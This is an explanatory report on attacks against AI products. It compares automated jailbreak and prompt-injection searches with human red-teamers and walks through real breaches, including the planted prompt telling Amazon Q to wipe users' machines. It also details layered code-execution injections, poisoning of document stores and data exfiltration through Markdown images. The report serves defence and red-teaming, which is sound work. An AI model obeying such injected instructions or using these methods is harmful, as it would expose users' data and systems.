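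In the third case study, a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But the winners submitted their solution last and the third-placed team submitted first, so the attack that used fewer queries may have taken longer to find.

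Some attackers get little feedback, such as spammers on Facebook. Facebook's spam detection has four layers, and the first ones are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that probe the system with many queries. It uses deep learning mainly in the last layer, which few events reach. The result depends on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer may not know that a machine-learning model was involved. A method that improves its input a little after each reply therefore lacks the feedback it needs.

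This evidence makes it likely, but doesn't prove, that simple attacks are the most common, at least against spam and phishing detectors. The researchers' own slides end with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Later work has added less evidence than the number of citations suggests. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated that there was no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade network intrusion detection, but it cited earlier work by Apruzzese. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) is the more independent check. Its researchers analysed 6,000 detection failures by hand and then tested the strategies they found. Both simple and computed changes badly weakened logo-based detectors, and leaving the logo out was enough to make such methods fail.

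### Strong attacks can look simple

Simple attacks may be common just because they take the least effort, so experiments are needed to show whether they are also the strongest. Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, often from tests with fixed lists of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used a lot of computing power, and their success rates were above 90% against most of the defences.

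They used four kinds of attack, though not on the same targets:

| Attack | How it works | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | GCG computes which tokens to change | One jailbreak defence, called RPO | 96% |
| Reinforcement learning | A model proposes attacks, receives scores and learns from them | Four defences, including RPO | 98% against RPO |
| Search | A model rewrites earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario | Eight prompt-injection defences | At best, 90% or more against seven and 71% against the other |
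| People | More than 500 contestants compete for $20,000 in prizes | Prompt-injection defences | At least one person succeeded in each of 29 scenarios shared with the search attack |

The gradient attack came within two points of reinforcement learning on the only defence where both were tested. Nasr and colleagues still call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommend methods that work directly on text. They are experts who have built gradient attacks themselves, but a comparison on one defence isn't enough to show how large the gap between the two methods is. They also never tested human attackers and the gradient attack on the same defence.

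The comparison between people and search is better. The search attack succeeded in 69% of the 29 shared scenarios, and the contestants together succeeded in all of them. But the contestants had an advantage, because many people tried each scenario while the search had one run. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. A product red team with a few testers on each operation is probably more like those three than the full group.

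The attacks found by automated methods often read like a con man's writing. Against RPO, reinforcement learning produced a request for material for a spy thriller. Against a filter meant to catch injected instructions, the search produced a note about a supposed company policy that required anyone who moved a calendar appointment to log the change by deleting a certain file. Neither contains the gibberish associated with GCG. They support Google's comparison with social engineering, but finding them took a capable language model and repeated access to the system under attack. Where the search succeeded, the median number of queries ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the defence and the model.

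An attack can be simple in its wording or in the work needed to find it, and Microsoft's lesson is better supported for wording. Copying a known attack takes the least work, but the fixed attack supplied with AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools such as email and calendars, never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without an added defence. The search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of cases, so a tester who tried only the copied attack would have missed the weakness.

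One of the 12 defences was Microsoft's Spotlighting, which uses special markers in the prompt to keep the model's attention on trusted text. Three people who helped to devise it also wrote the paper on Microsoft's 100 products. With Spotlighting in place, fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, but the search attack's success rate reached 99% against the same model.

### Where computed attacks matter

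Images differ from text in how well automated attacks work. Nasr and colleagues note that simple algorithms needing little compute break defences for image classifiers far more reliably than people can. A vision language model accepts images in its prompt, so it shares some of this weakness. This is why NVIDIA's security team returned to a technique researchers developed for image classifiers in the previous decade.

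The danger has also grown because a vision language model can produce any word it knows, while an image classifier can choose only from a fixed list of labels. A classifier at the traffic light might confuse "stop" with "go", but NVIDIA used the same method to make PaliGemma 2 answer "eject". The developers of a car's software may have planned for a wrong answer but not for a word they had never considered. NVIDIA therefore advises developers to check how the rest of the system handles unexpected output.

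The demonstration is still some way from an attack on a real car because it assumes complete access to the model and control of the whole image. NVIDIA also tried changing only a small white square, to represent a sticker on the traffic light, but found such patches so brittle that a real sticker would probably fail unless its placement was pixel-perfect. Shadows and camera noise can also make them fail. An attacker can make a patch more robust by randomly moving, rotating and relighting the image while computing the patch. NVIDIA doesn't report whether writing "go" on the picture would also have worked. Microsoft's operation suggests it might have, and a tester would want to try that first.

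Software agents that operate a computer by reading screenshots look like the more practical target. NVIDIA's example is an attacker who controls only a banner advertisement in the browser. The attacker doesn't have to account for shadows or camera noise, although the advertisement's size and position may vary. If nobody is watching the screen, the attacker also doesn't need to hide the changes to the advertisement, and having fewer restrictions makes the attack easier to compute.

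Hiding instructions in an image matters when a person might look at it. Microsoft's overlaid instructions were readable by anyone who saw the image. SecurityWeek's *Attackers Could Exploit AI Vision Models Using Imperceptible Image Changes* reports that Cisco researchers found attackers could create images with instructions that are too degraded for a person to read but that a vision language model still follows. If a product reads pictures from strangers, a tester who tries only legible text would miss this kind of attack. Testers have the strongest reason to compute such images when the product runs on a model that the attacker can download.

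## Real breaches of AI products and what they cost the attacker

Product red teams work to a schedule and under rules, so their success with simple attacks may be a poor guide to what criminals do. Incidents outside the companies' own tests offer a check. Some were break-ins without permission, and others were demonstrations by researchers who reported them to the company. Both kinds show that an attack is possible, and a confirmed break-in also shows that somebody thought it worth the effort.

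Three confirmed attacks that left a useful public record are the theft of access tokens from the Drift chat agent, the tampering with Amazon's Q coding assistant, and the malware that spread around the OpenClaw assistant.

### Drift: keys to other companies' records

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its maker, Salesloft, connects it to each company's other software, especially Salesforce, where many firms keep their sales and support records. To make the connection, a company gives Drift an OAuth token, which lets one service act inside another without a password. Salesloft claims more than 5,000 customers (Krebs on Security, 2025), so it held tokens that gave access to many companies' data.

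Between March and June 2025, intruders had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, the service where it keeps program code. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* quotes the company as saying that they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. The intruders then got into Drift's part of Amazon's cloud and took the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from customers to between 8 and 18 August. These Google analysts think the thieves mainly wanted credentials. The thieves copied records in bulk, then searched them for passwords and cloud keys that would let them into other systems.

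One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline. The intruder logged in with a stolen credential on 12 August. On 14 August, the intruder spent hours counting records, studying how support staff handled cases and looking up how many requests the system allowed. On 17 August, the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes with Salesforce's bulk-export function, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare learned of the breach from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August. Its staff searched the stolen text, found 104 Cloudflare API tokens (keys that let software use its services) and replaced them all.

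The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. By September, 22 had confirmed that they were, according to a later Hacker News report (2025). The damage varied a lot. The software company Elastic found one exposed email account and no harm to its Salesforce system.

The intruders used ordinary tools, although Cloudflare calls the attack sophisticated. Its logs show TruffleHog, a free program that looks for passwords and keys, and scripts that used common Python libraries. The intruders were certainly patient, as about five months passed between their first access to GitHub and the thefts. When CyberScoop reported on Salesloft's findings, the company had not explained how they got into its GitHub account, so outsiders can't estimate what the whole operation cost. A reused password would have cost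 them almost nothing, and an unknown flaw in GitHub could have cost a great deal. Once they had the tokens, they could attack each additional victim at little extra cost.

None of these accounts describes anyone trying to deceive the chatbot. According to SecurityWeek (2025), Salesloft says the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift. If that is right, a red team could have spent weeks attacking the chat agent without finding the way in. A customer's red team working under rules like Google's, which put other companies' systems off limits, couldn't have found it either.

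### Amazon Q: a stranger's code in an official release

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant available as an extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software. In July 2025 somebody planted a prompt in the extension that told the assistant to wipe the user's machine and delete cloud resources. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports more than 964,000 total installations of the extension, but that figure covers the period since its launch and doesn't show how many people received the altered version.

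The extension is open source, so anyone can propose a code change, known as a pull request. An Amazon service called CodeBuild automatically built these proposals, which meant running strangers' code on a machine that also held a key to the repository. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, reports in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that the attacker used this setup to read the key from the machine's memory, and that the key had broader permissions than it should have had. The attacker could therefore add code to the repository, and Amazon's release process shipped it in version 1.84.0.

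The hacker describes an easier attack, claiming in 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* to have simply submitted a pull request. SC Media, drawing on the same interview, dates the pull request to 13 July and quotes the hacker's boast that Amazon handed over "admin credentials on a silver platter". The two accounts are consistent if the pull request contained the code that read the memory. In that case, the attack required a GitHub account, some knowledge of build systems and probably very little money.

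JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) describes how the planted code passed a plain-English prompt to Q's command-line tool and left the AI agent to produce the destructive commands. The attack depended on the product running code written by a model, the weakness NVIDIA's testers put first in their advice. But the attacker could already ship ordinary malicious code to every user who updated, so they didn't need the model to do damage.

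The prompt did no known harm. AWS says a syntax error stopped the planted code from running. The hacker says the wiper was deliberately defective, meant as a warning and a test of whether Amazon would admit to bad security. Both may be true. Because the code never ran, nobody knows whether the assistant would have obeyed the prompt. Kevin McLaughlin of The Information wrote that if the hacker was testing Amazon's openness, AWS failed.

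### OpenClaw: exposed assistants and poisoned add-ons

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer and connects to services such as email, calendars and food delivery. It became popular in the last week of January 2026. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) counted 21,639 installations reachable from the internet on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so the owners had probably made these installations reachable themselves. Most still required a token for access.

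Other counts need the same care. *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups* (Cheek, 2026), a post by the security firm Flare, reports more than 30,000 exposed installations in one passage and more than 312,000 with the default port open in another. An open port doesn't mean that an outsider can use the assistant. Microsoft's revised taxonomy of agent failures reports a narrower and more useful figure of over 1,800 installations that leaked keys and credentials within the first week. It is not known how many of their owners lost anything.

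The better-documented attacks came through ClawHub, a marketplace for "skills", add-ons that give the assistant new abilities. Anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish one. In a campaign known as ClawHavoc, criminals uploaded hundreds of malicious skills, some under names that resembled popular ones. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, collects the counts. A first audit by Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12%. Bitdefender then found at least 824 among more than 10,700, or about 8%, and later reports raised the total to 1,184. One account was responsible for 354.

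Li and colleagues conclude in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) that the marketplace's rules kept the cost of each attempt near zero. They also describe how attackers inflate downloads and ratings, and mention a malicious skill that reached the top of its category before anyone detected it.

Much of the campaign deceived users rather than attacking the model. According to *ASTELD*, the skills showed fake error messages that persuaded people to paste in a command, which installed Atomic Stealer, malware that takes saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The assistant's popularity brought in victims, but the method of theft was old.

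Hudson Rock, a company that tracks file-stealing malware, found that one such program had taken a user's OpenClaw folder, including an access token, a private key and the assistant's memory files, which probably held notes on the user's messages and appointments. The malware had no component written for OpenClaw and was collecting any file that looked sensitive.

Cheek also reports that criminals exploited CVE-2026-25253, a software flaw that Microsoft says let an attacker run code after one click. But the post conflates the flaw with the ClawHavoc campaign, so it is weak evidence that anyone exploited the flaw.

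### What researchers have demonstrated

Researchers have attacked Amazon Q in ways that look more like a red-team exercise. In *The Month of AI Bugs*, the blog Embrace The Red used indirect prompt injection, showing that instructions hidden in a file could make the assistant run commands. According to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), the developer must have an open chat session and access the malicious file, after which some commands could run without anyone's approval. Invisible characters could hide the instructions from a person reading the file. The attack takes little more effort than writing the file, but it works on one developer at a time. The real attacker had put the prompt into the product and could have reached everyone who installed it.

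Wiz's *CodeBreach* examines the route the real attacker had used and describes a similar fault in how AWS had set up CodeBuild for some of its own projects. CodeBuild automatically built proposals from GitHub accounts whose numbers were on a trusted list, but the check also accepted longer numbers that contained a trusted one. According to eSecurity Planet's *AWS Console Supply Chain Flaw Could Have Enabled GitHub Repo Hijacks*, GitHub issues about 200,000 new account numbers a day in sequence, so a usable one came up roughly every five days.

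Wiz used such an account to submit a pull request to the repository of a widely used Amazon programming kit and read a key out of the build machine's memory. The hardening Amazon added after the Q incident didn't prevent this. Wiz stopped there and reported the fault on 25 August 2025, about a month after the Q incident became public. AWS replaced credentials, checked its other open-source repositories for the same mistake and found no sign that anyone else had used it (AWS, 2026).

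| Case | Entry point | What the attacker needed | Damage | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, confirmed attack | Salesloft's GitHub account, then stored tokens | Unknown for the first step; after that, free tools and patience | Customer records and credentials; 22 companies had confirmed an impact by September 2025 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens; Google cut the link to its email service |
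| Amazon Q, confirmed attack | A pull request that CodeBuild ran automatically | A GitHub account and knowledge of build systems | None known | New credentials and a clean version, 1.85.0 |
| ClawHavoc, confirmed attack | Malicious skills in an open marketplace | A week-old GitHub account and malware | Passwords and wallets at risk; number of victims unknown | OpenClaw adopted the VirusTotal malware scanner, which *ASTELD* considers insufficient |
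| CodeBreach, demonstration | A flawed check on who could start a build | A GitHub account with the right number, and close knowledge of CodeBuild | None | Corrected settings, new credentials and an audit of other projects |

### Why cheap attacks dominate

The incidents partly match what red teams report. No attacker computed an input from a model's gradients, and the attackers got in through the accounts and software around the model. But they used even more conventional methods than the testers do. Microsoft's red team relies heavily on indirect prompt injection to get into agents, whereas none of the three confirmed attacks used it to get in.

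All three cases fit the obvious explanation that attackers choose easy attacks because those are enough. A criminal who can get a working key from a build machine has no reason to study the model. Fabian and Rosenblatt explain that Google's red team plans its exercises on the same assumption. The cases don't confirm that this was their reason, though, because they would look the same whatever other attacks the attackers had considered and rejected. They also don't show how much a harder attack would have gained.

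Lack of access to the model explains less. Neither the Drift theft nor ClawHavoc's fake error messages required the model, so its hidden parameters can't have held those attackers back. The Amazon Q attacker did want a model to act, and wrote an ordinary instruction, but the code failed before the model could refuse. A proper test of this explanation would need attackers who could download a model, wanted to manipulate it, and still chose to write prompts by hand, and none of these cases meets all three conditions.

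There is better evidence that stolen credentials are profitable. The Drift thieves searched the records they took for more credentials, and the ClawHavoc malware targeted passwords and wallets. Using a valid token also attracts less attention than breaking in. Joshua Wright of the security firm Counter Hack wrote in a June 2025 column quoted by Krebs on Security that attackers who abuse legitimate access use "the resources already available to them as authorized users". That is one reason such attacks often go undetected. No source gives the thieves' earnings, though, and profit can't explain every case, since the Amazon Q hacker's stated aim was to embarrass a company.

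Subtle attacks may also go unnoticed or unreported, so a list of known incidents can't show that they don't happen. Apruzzese and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they searched for real uses of gradients. The Drift case suggests that the gap between actual and known attacks could be large. The intruders were in Salesloft's GitHub account from March, the public learned of a problem in August, and Cloudflare found out eleven days after its own breach began. Cloudflare could reconstruct the theft from leftover logs, even though the intruder had deleted the export job. But if a hidden instruction made an assistant leave a warning out of a summary, there might be no unusual login or large download to find.

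Companies may also keep quiet about attacks they do notice. Google counted more than 700 possible Drift victims, against 22 confirmations, but the difference doesn't show how many stayed silent. Google's count includes every organisation it thought might be affected, and some may have lost little or nothing, as Elastic did.

The cases support two of the explanations, that cheap attacks suffice and that credentials are worth stealing, but don't show which matters more. They suggest that a lack of model access mattered little to these attackers, though they don't include attacks that went undetected. Fabian and Rosenblatt argue that a model on its own is generally an unattractive target, except to someone who wants to steal its parameters, but that an agent with business documents and the power to act is a very interesting target. As companies connect more agents to valuable data, manipulating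 a model could become the easier way to reach that data.

### Whether AI attackers change the price

A long chain of attacks takes a person a lot of time because any step can fail. Suppose a break-in needs five steps in a row, each works 60% of the time, and a failure means starting again. The whole chain then works about 8% of the time, so the attacker will need about 13 attempts on average. If each attempt takes two days, that is most of a month's work, and using a stolen password looks like a much better use of the attacker's time. If an AI agent can make an attempt in an hour, and many agents can work at once, the chain becomes practical.

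A criminal would still have to pay for computing power and find a capable model that cooperated. He could have the agents try simple attacks thousands of times instead of long attack chains, which would make cheap attacks more common.

The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes a criminal operation that used AI for mass exploitation and credential theft. Its alerts went to a private Telegram chat between a bot and one human. Others may have worked with him elsewhere, but the set-up suggests that one person could oversee attacks on many targets. AI seems to have let him handle more targets, but he still wanted credentials, as the Drift thieves did.

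Attackers don't need AI to steal data quickly. The Drift intruder exported Cloudflare's support records in three minutes with a standard function, but took longer to prepare, including hours spent learning how the system worked. Fabian and Rosenblatt warn that attackers who use AI move through a network at machine speed, so the data may be gone before an alert reaches security staff. If agents also shorten the preparation, defenders will lose the days in which they might have noticed an intruder looking around.

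Red teams will have to reconsider some of the attacks they leave out. A tester who assumes the attacker is a human criminal can reasonably skip an attack chain that would take a month, because the criminal would give up or find an easier victim. That reasoning fails if hundreds of AI agents can work on the chain at once.

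## Security weaknesses in the software around the model

AI companies' own product red teams report that many of the serious weaknesses they find are in the ordinary software around a model, so they test the whole product. Similarly, the thieves who copied records from Drift's customers didn't need to trick its chatbot, and the Amazon Q attacker got in through a build system.

Harang points out that a language model on its own has no knowledge beyond its training data, keeps no record of a conversation unless the application resends the earlier messages, and is poor at tasks such as arithmetic. Developers make up for this by adding document search, tools, stored conversations and a web page that displays the answers. Harang writes in his slides that "this is where the trouble starts". Each addition gives the model more to read or more to act with, and an attacker may be able to use either.

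Bullwinkel and colleagues add that two applications built on the same model may be open to very different attacks. A team that attacks only the model may find failures that don't occur in the product, and will probably miss weaknesses in the databases, input filters and cloud services that a real attacker would use. In the abstract of a talk, *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications* (2024), the same Microsoft team writes that prompt injection gets all the attention but traditional security failures are "still top billing". One of its examples is credentials left in the source code of a Copilot.

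Neither the abstract nor the later paper counts findings by type, so outsiders can't check that ranking. In October 2025 NVIDIA, also without giving counts, named the three most significant findings from its assessments of dozens of AI applications: running code that a model wrote, document stores with the wrong permissions, and answers that send data out when a browser displays them.

### Running code that a model wrote

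If a sales manager asks an assistant which region sold the most last quarter, the model can't be trusted to add up the figures, so the developer has it write a short program, which the application runs. Python's built-in `exec` and `eval` functions run any text as code. NVIDIA finds that developers may start by using them to draw charts and then extend them to calculations, database queries and data analysis.

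An attacker puts an instruction into the question, or into a document the model will read. The model then writes a program that contains the attacker's commands, and the application runs the program with its own permissions. This gives the attacker remote code execution, the ability to run commands on somebody else's machine.

Harang described a case in 2024 in which the developers had taken precautions. One call to a model checked that the question was on topic, and another wrote the code, which could use only a limited part of Python on a table the application had already loaded. But the application also showed users the intermediate results, including those of the topic check, and the restricted Python still allowed an indirect route to the functions that control the operating system. Kai Greshake, a member of the team, wrote a prompt with five layers, which the slides call an "onion":

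1. The outer layer got past the topic check.
2. The next controlled two values that the application extracted from the question.
3. A third made the model produce the attacker's code.
4. That code broke out of the restricted Python.
5. At the centre was a command of the attacker's choice for the machine itself.

NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, a post from November 2025, lists the same five layers and probably describes the same attack. It adds that the workflow relied on PandasAI, an outside library that turns questions into Python. The library checked the code for dangerous operations before running it. NVIDIA's testers got around the check by calling functions in untrusted libraries that trusted libraries had imported.

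An outside researcher publicly reported a first problem with the library in April 2023, and NVIDIA reported more in June 2024. The library's maintainers released a fix less than three weeks after NVIDIA's report. In November they confirmed that the fix stopped the original demonstration, and five days later NVIDIA sent a new demonstration that bypassed the fix. The flaw received its public number, CVE-2024-12366, in February 2025. The maintainers have since added a language model that judges whether code is safe and an extension that runs the code in a separate container. NVIDIA thinks attackers can also bypass the language model.

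NVIDIA's preferred repair is for the application to work out from the model's answer what the user wants, then choose from a fixed list of permitted functions, without running any of the model's code. The sales manager's question would become a call to a function that totals sales by region, with the quarter filled in. The assistant can then answer only questions somebody has written a function for. If a product needs free-form code, NVIDIA says to run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which the program can't reach anything valuable. In the example in Harang's slides, an intruder gets a shell for only 30 seconds, with no external network. The slides list blocking the release as the short-term measure.

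The PandasAI case is good evidence that filtering code is not enough, because the testers bypassed the filter again after it was repaired. It is weaker evidence that sandboxes work, since NVIDIA doesn't report attacking the new container.

Harang finds that many plugins, the components that connect a model to a tool, use whatever database query or web address the model produces from a request. He cites two flaws in old versions of LangChain, a toolkit for building applications that use models. One let attackers supply database commands, and the other let them choose addresses for the server to fetch. The fix is to let the model supply only a few values, such as a date or customer number, and have ordinary code check them. Harang told TechTarget that companies should harden a plugin until they would be comfortable exposing it to the internet.

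### Document stores with the wrong permissions

A product that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions using a store of documents. NVIDIA's second finding covers two faults that let some users read documents they shouldn't see and some outsiders add their own.

Read permissions go wrong in three ways:

- **The original permissions are wrong.** Somebody left a folder open to the whole company in Confluence or Google Workspace, and the mistake carries over when the application copies the documents into its store.
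- **The store loses the permissions.** The application often reads the source with a single token that can open everything, and the store doesn't record which employee could open which file.
- **The store is out of date.** An employee loses access to a file, but the change takes time to reach the store, and until then the assistant still answers questions from it.

None of these problems requires an attacker. The open folder may have been harmless for years because nobody knew its name. Harang notes in the slides that people are terrible at maintaining permissions and that RAG systems are "really good at search". An employee who asks an innocent question about next year's budget might receive a summary of the redundancy plans.

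NVIDIA recommends reviewing how the application gets permission to read each source. Harang suggests leaving out badly organised sources until someone has cleaned them up, and using the assistant to find documents that are too widely shared.

Data can also leak through a product's filters and logs. Harang gives the example of a filter that blocks any mention of a secret project. When an employee tries partial names, the assistant replies that it has no information. When he types the full name, it refuses to discuss the subject, which confirms that the project exists. In another example, an interviewer keeps notes on job candidates on his laptop and asks a cloud-hosted model to summarise them. The model's logs then contain long extracts from the notes, and the people who can read the logs may have no right to read the notes. Harang considers the logging problem easy to fix by not logging prompts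 and answers and putting that in the supplier's contract. For the filter problem, he advises keeping sensitive documents away from the model. NVIDIA (2024) summarised the talk by warning that somebody can get a model to reveal any data it has access to.

Write access is harder to restrict. If an assistant searches a user's email, anyone who can email the user can add text to the data it searches. An attacker can write an email that the search will match to a likely question and include instructions for the model. When the user asks that question, the application retrieves the email and passes the instructions to the model. Harang's team did something similar by silently sharing a malicious Google document with the victim. NVIDIA says attackers can target such documents so narrowly that they become extremely difficult to detect. For instance, an email that affects only answers about one supplier's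 bank details would not change the answer to a tester's question about holidays.

The obvious repair would remove the feature. An assistant can't summarise a day's email without reading messages from strangers, so NVIDIA proposes limiting the damage elsewhere:

- Keep external email out of the store, or make it a separate source so that it can't affect other answers.
- Let users choose between their own documents, their organisation's and everything.
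- Check that the documents the search returns are relevant to the question.
- Answer questions on subjects such as personnel policy from a small official collection that few people can edit.

Attackers could still get around each measure. A malicious employee's documents would count as the organisation's own, and a malicious email about bank details would still be relevant to a question about them. Harang also recommends showing links to the source documents, which at least lets a suspicious user see that an answer drew on a stranger's document.

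### Answers that carry data out

The third weakness is in how an application displays answers. Models often format text in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images, and the application turns this into a web page. A hidden instruction in an email can exploit this in four steps:

1. The instruction tells the model to collect something private, such as the conversation so far.
2. The model encodes the data and adds it to the end of a web address on the attacker's server.
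3. It presents the address as the location of an image.
4. The user's browser requests the image automatically, and the private data arrives in the attacker's server log.

A displayed link can send data out in much the same way, but the user has to click it. Markdown can hide the real address behind harmless wording. In Harang's demonstration, text injected through the document store first got past a filter meant to remove links, then offered the user "an extremely cool and very normal website".

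Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, published the technique in mid-2023. NVIDIA's testers were still finding it in October 2025, although the fixes are well understood. A content security policy, which the browser enforces, can limit images to a list of safe sites. The application can show a link's full address before opening it, or make users copy the address by hand. It can also try to strip links and formatting from answers or, as a last resort, turn off active content entirely.

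These repairs differ in strength. Microsoft (2025), describing its defences against indirect prompt injection, distinguishes deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model writes, from probabilistic ones, which only make success less likely. The browser rule is deterministic for images from sites outside the list. A filter that tries to recognise bad links can miss one, as Harang's did. After Rehberger reported the image attack to Microsoft, the company blocked that route deterministically and then blocked related ones, including certain untrusted links.

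Attackers could still extract data after images and links are blocked. Microsoft's examples include an assistant that can write to public code repositories and could therefore publish private data there. An attacker could also use a tool call he can only observe, because whether the call is made reveals one bit. An eight-character password in standard eight-bit encoding would take 64 of these signals, which a program could send quickly.

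### Old flaws in Microsoft's products

The fifth case study in Bullwinkel and colleagues' paper shows that a serious finding may have little to do with AI. The testers scanned the services of a generative AI application for processing video and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for converting video. They made a malicious playlist file (a text file listing where to find the pieces of a video), uploaded it, and checked the application's replies for details of internal resources.

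The weakness is called server-side request forgery: an outsider who can't contact a company's internal systems directly can sometimes make one of its servers contact them for him. All three techniques recorded for this operation come from MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. A tester who only typed prompts would not have found the flaw, and improving the model would not have removed it.

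The service updated FFmpeg, which removed the known flaw, and moved it to an isolated environment without access to network resources. The isolation limits what an attacker could do with another flaw in FFmpeg, just as a sandbox limits what model-written code can do.

Another Microsoft operation combined weaknesses in the model and the software. It had three steps:

1. The testers used prompt injections in a low-resource language, meaning one with little text available for training, to find out which internal Python functions the application had.
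2. They hid instructions in content the model read, which made it write a script that called those functions.
3. They executed the script and extracted private user data.

The testers wrote all the injections by hand. A list of function names is of little use to an attacker by itself, and a script does nothing until something runs it. Proper isolation at the third step would probably have stopped the theft even if both injections had worked. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't name the product or describe its repair, so it isn't clear which step Microsoft blocked.

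### Reading encrypted answers by their length

Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a flaw in how chatbots send their answers. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues showed that someone who can watch a user's encrypted traffic can work out part of an assistant's answers without breaking the encryption.

Assistants send their answers token by token so that users can watch them appear. The encryption hides the content of each message but not its size:

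encrypted size = original size + a constant

Many services sent the whole answer so far with every new token. If the answer begins "I have an itchy rash" and each message is a constant 100 bytes larger than its text, the message sizes are 101, 106, 109, 115 and 120. Subtracting each size from the next gives 5, 3, 6 and 5, the lengths of the last four words with the space before each. Many sentences fit those lengths, so the researchers trained a language model to guess the most likely one. Guessing was easier because assistants reused stock phrases, particularly at the start of an answer.

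In a test on 10,000 GPT-4 answers, the method identified the topic of 55% of opening segments, which are roughly sentences, and reconstructed 29% with high accuracy. The paper's abstract applies these figures to whole responses, but its detailed results show that the method identified the topic of only 38% of whole responses and accurately reconstructed about 5%. Bullwinkel and colleagues' statement that an attacker could "accurately reconstruct" responses is therefore too strong for most responses. Exposing the topic alone may still harm a user who is asking about a disease or a divorce.

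The attack also worked on real traffic, but less well when services grouped tokens together. It identified the topic of 18% of opening segments from OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs. The figure was 30% to 41% for Microsoft's Copilot, even though the researchers had trained their model only on GPT-4's answers.

Weiss and colleagues suggested three fixes, each with a drawback. Random padding disguises the packet sizes but uses more bandwidth. Sending tokens in larger groups makes the display less smooth. Sending the whole answer at once hides the token lengths but makes the user wait.

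Later work suggests that partial measures aren't enough. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used the sizes and timing of encrypted messages to identify a conversation's topic across 28 models. They trained classifiers to pick out questions about the legality of money laundering from 11,716 unrelated questions, then projected the results to a setting where only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target topic. In that projection, an attacker could catch 5% to 20% of the target conversations for 17 of the models without flagging any others. The attack worked even against some services that grouped tokens. Padding, grouping and inserting extra messages each helped, but none gave complete protection.

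The test used one topic and the ratio is a projection, so a government watching millions of varied conversations might do worse. It might also do better, because the attack improved with more training data. The flaw is a conventional security weakness with no complete, low-overhead fix.

### Assuming the attacker wrote the answer

Bullwinkel and colleagues' seventh lesson is that language models amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones. They conclude that developers should assume a model given untrusted input can produce any output, and that private information in the input may appear in the output. Harang reached the same conclusion in 2024. In his slides, he advises developers to "treat LLM output as attacker controllable" and defines an attacker as anyone who can get content into the prompt.

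His explanation starts with how a model works. It chooses each token at random according to calculated probabilities, so an unlikely token will eventually appear, and the model can't go back and remove it. It also can't reliably tell instructions from data. In one of his examples, a user asks for a German translation of a sentence that says to forget the translation and give the square root of 144. One of the answers gives the square root and no translation.

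Under the rule, developers of the email copilot should treat every summary as if the scammer had written it. They should check any link in the summary, and any command the copilot passes to another program, as carefully as they would check a link from a stranger. Testers also don't need to find a working injection before they examine what the rest of the product would do with a malicious answer.

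The rule helps less when the text itself is harmful. Harang's team found that attackers could tamper with summaries and make assistants give wrong answers. A sandbox can't stop a false statement that the finance director has approved an invoice, and browser rules will let it appear like any other text.

### Google's forecast of ordinary attacks

In 2023, Fabian and Crisp of Google predicted that most attacks on real AI systems would be "run-of-the-mill" cyber threats, and the confirmed break-ins at Drift, Amazon Q and ClawHub fit that forecast. Their report still concentrates on six types of attack particular to AI, because they meant these to supplement conventional red-team exercises. The table shows their list as of July 2023.

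| Attack type (July 2023) | What the attacker does | Google's invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attack | Puts instructions in text the model reads | Hidden text tells a phishing filter to pass an email |
| Training data extraction | Gets a model to repeat what it memorised | An email autocomplete reveals that a colleague is looking for a new job |
| Backdoor | Alters the model so that a trigger produces a chosen result, or hides code in the model file | A student gets top marks for any essay containing "Serendipity" |
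| Adversarial example | Alters an input so that the model misreads it | Added noise makes a website mistake a user for a celebrity |
| Data poisoning | Tampers with the training data | Somebody buys expired web domains and fills them with praise for a politician |
| Exfiltration | Copies the model, or trains an imitation on its answers | A phishing email leads to an engineer who can open the model file |

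The list covers attacks on models better than weaknesses in products. It has no entry for a document store that ignores permissions or a web page that leaks data through an image, although a prompt attack could exploit either. The report describes stealing a model file after a phishing email as a more typical attack.

### What conventional controls can and cannot fix

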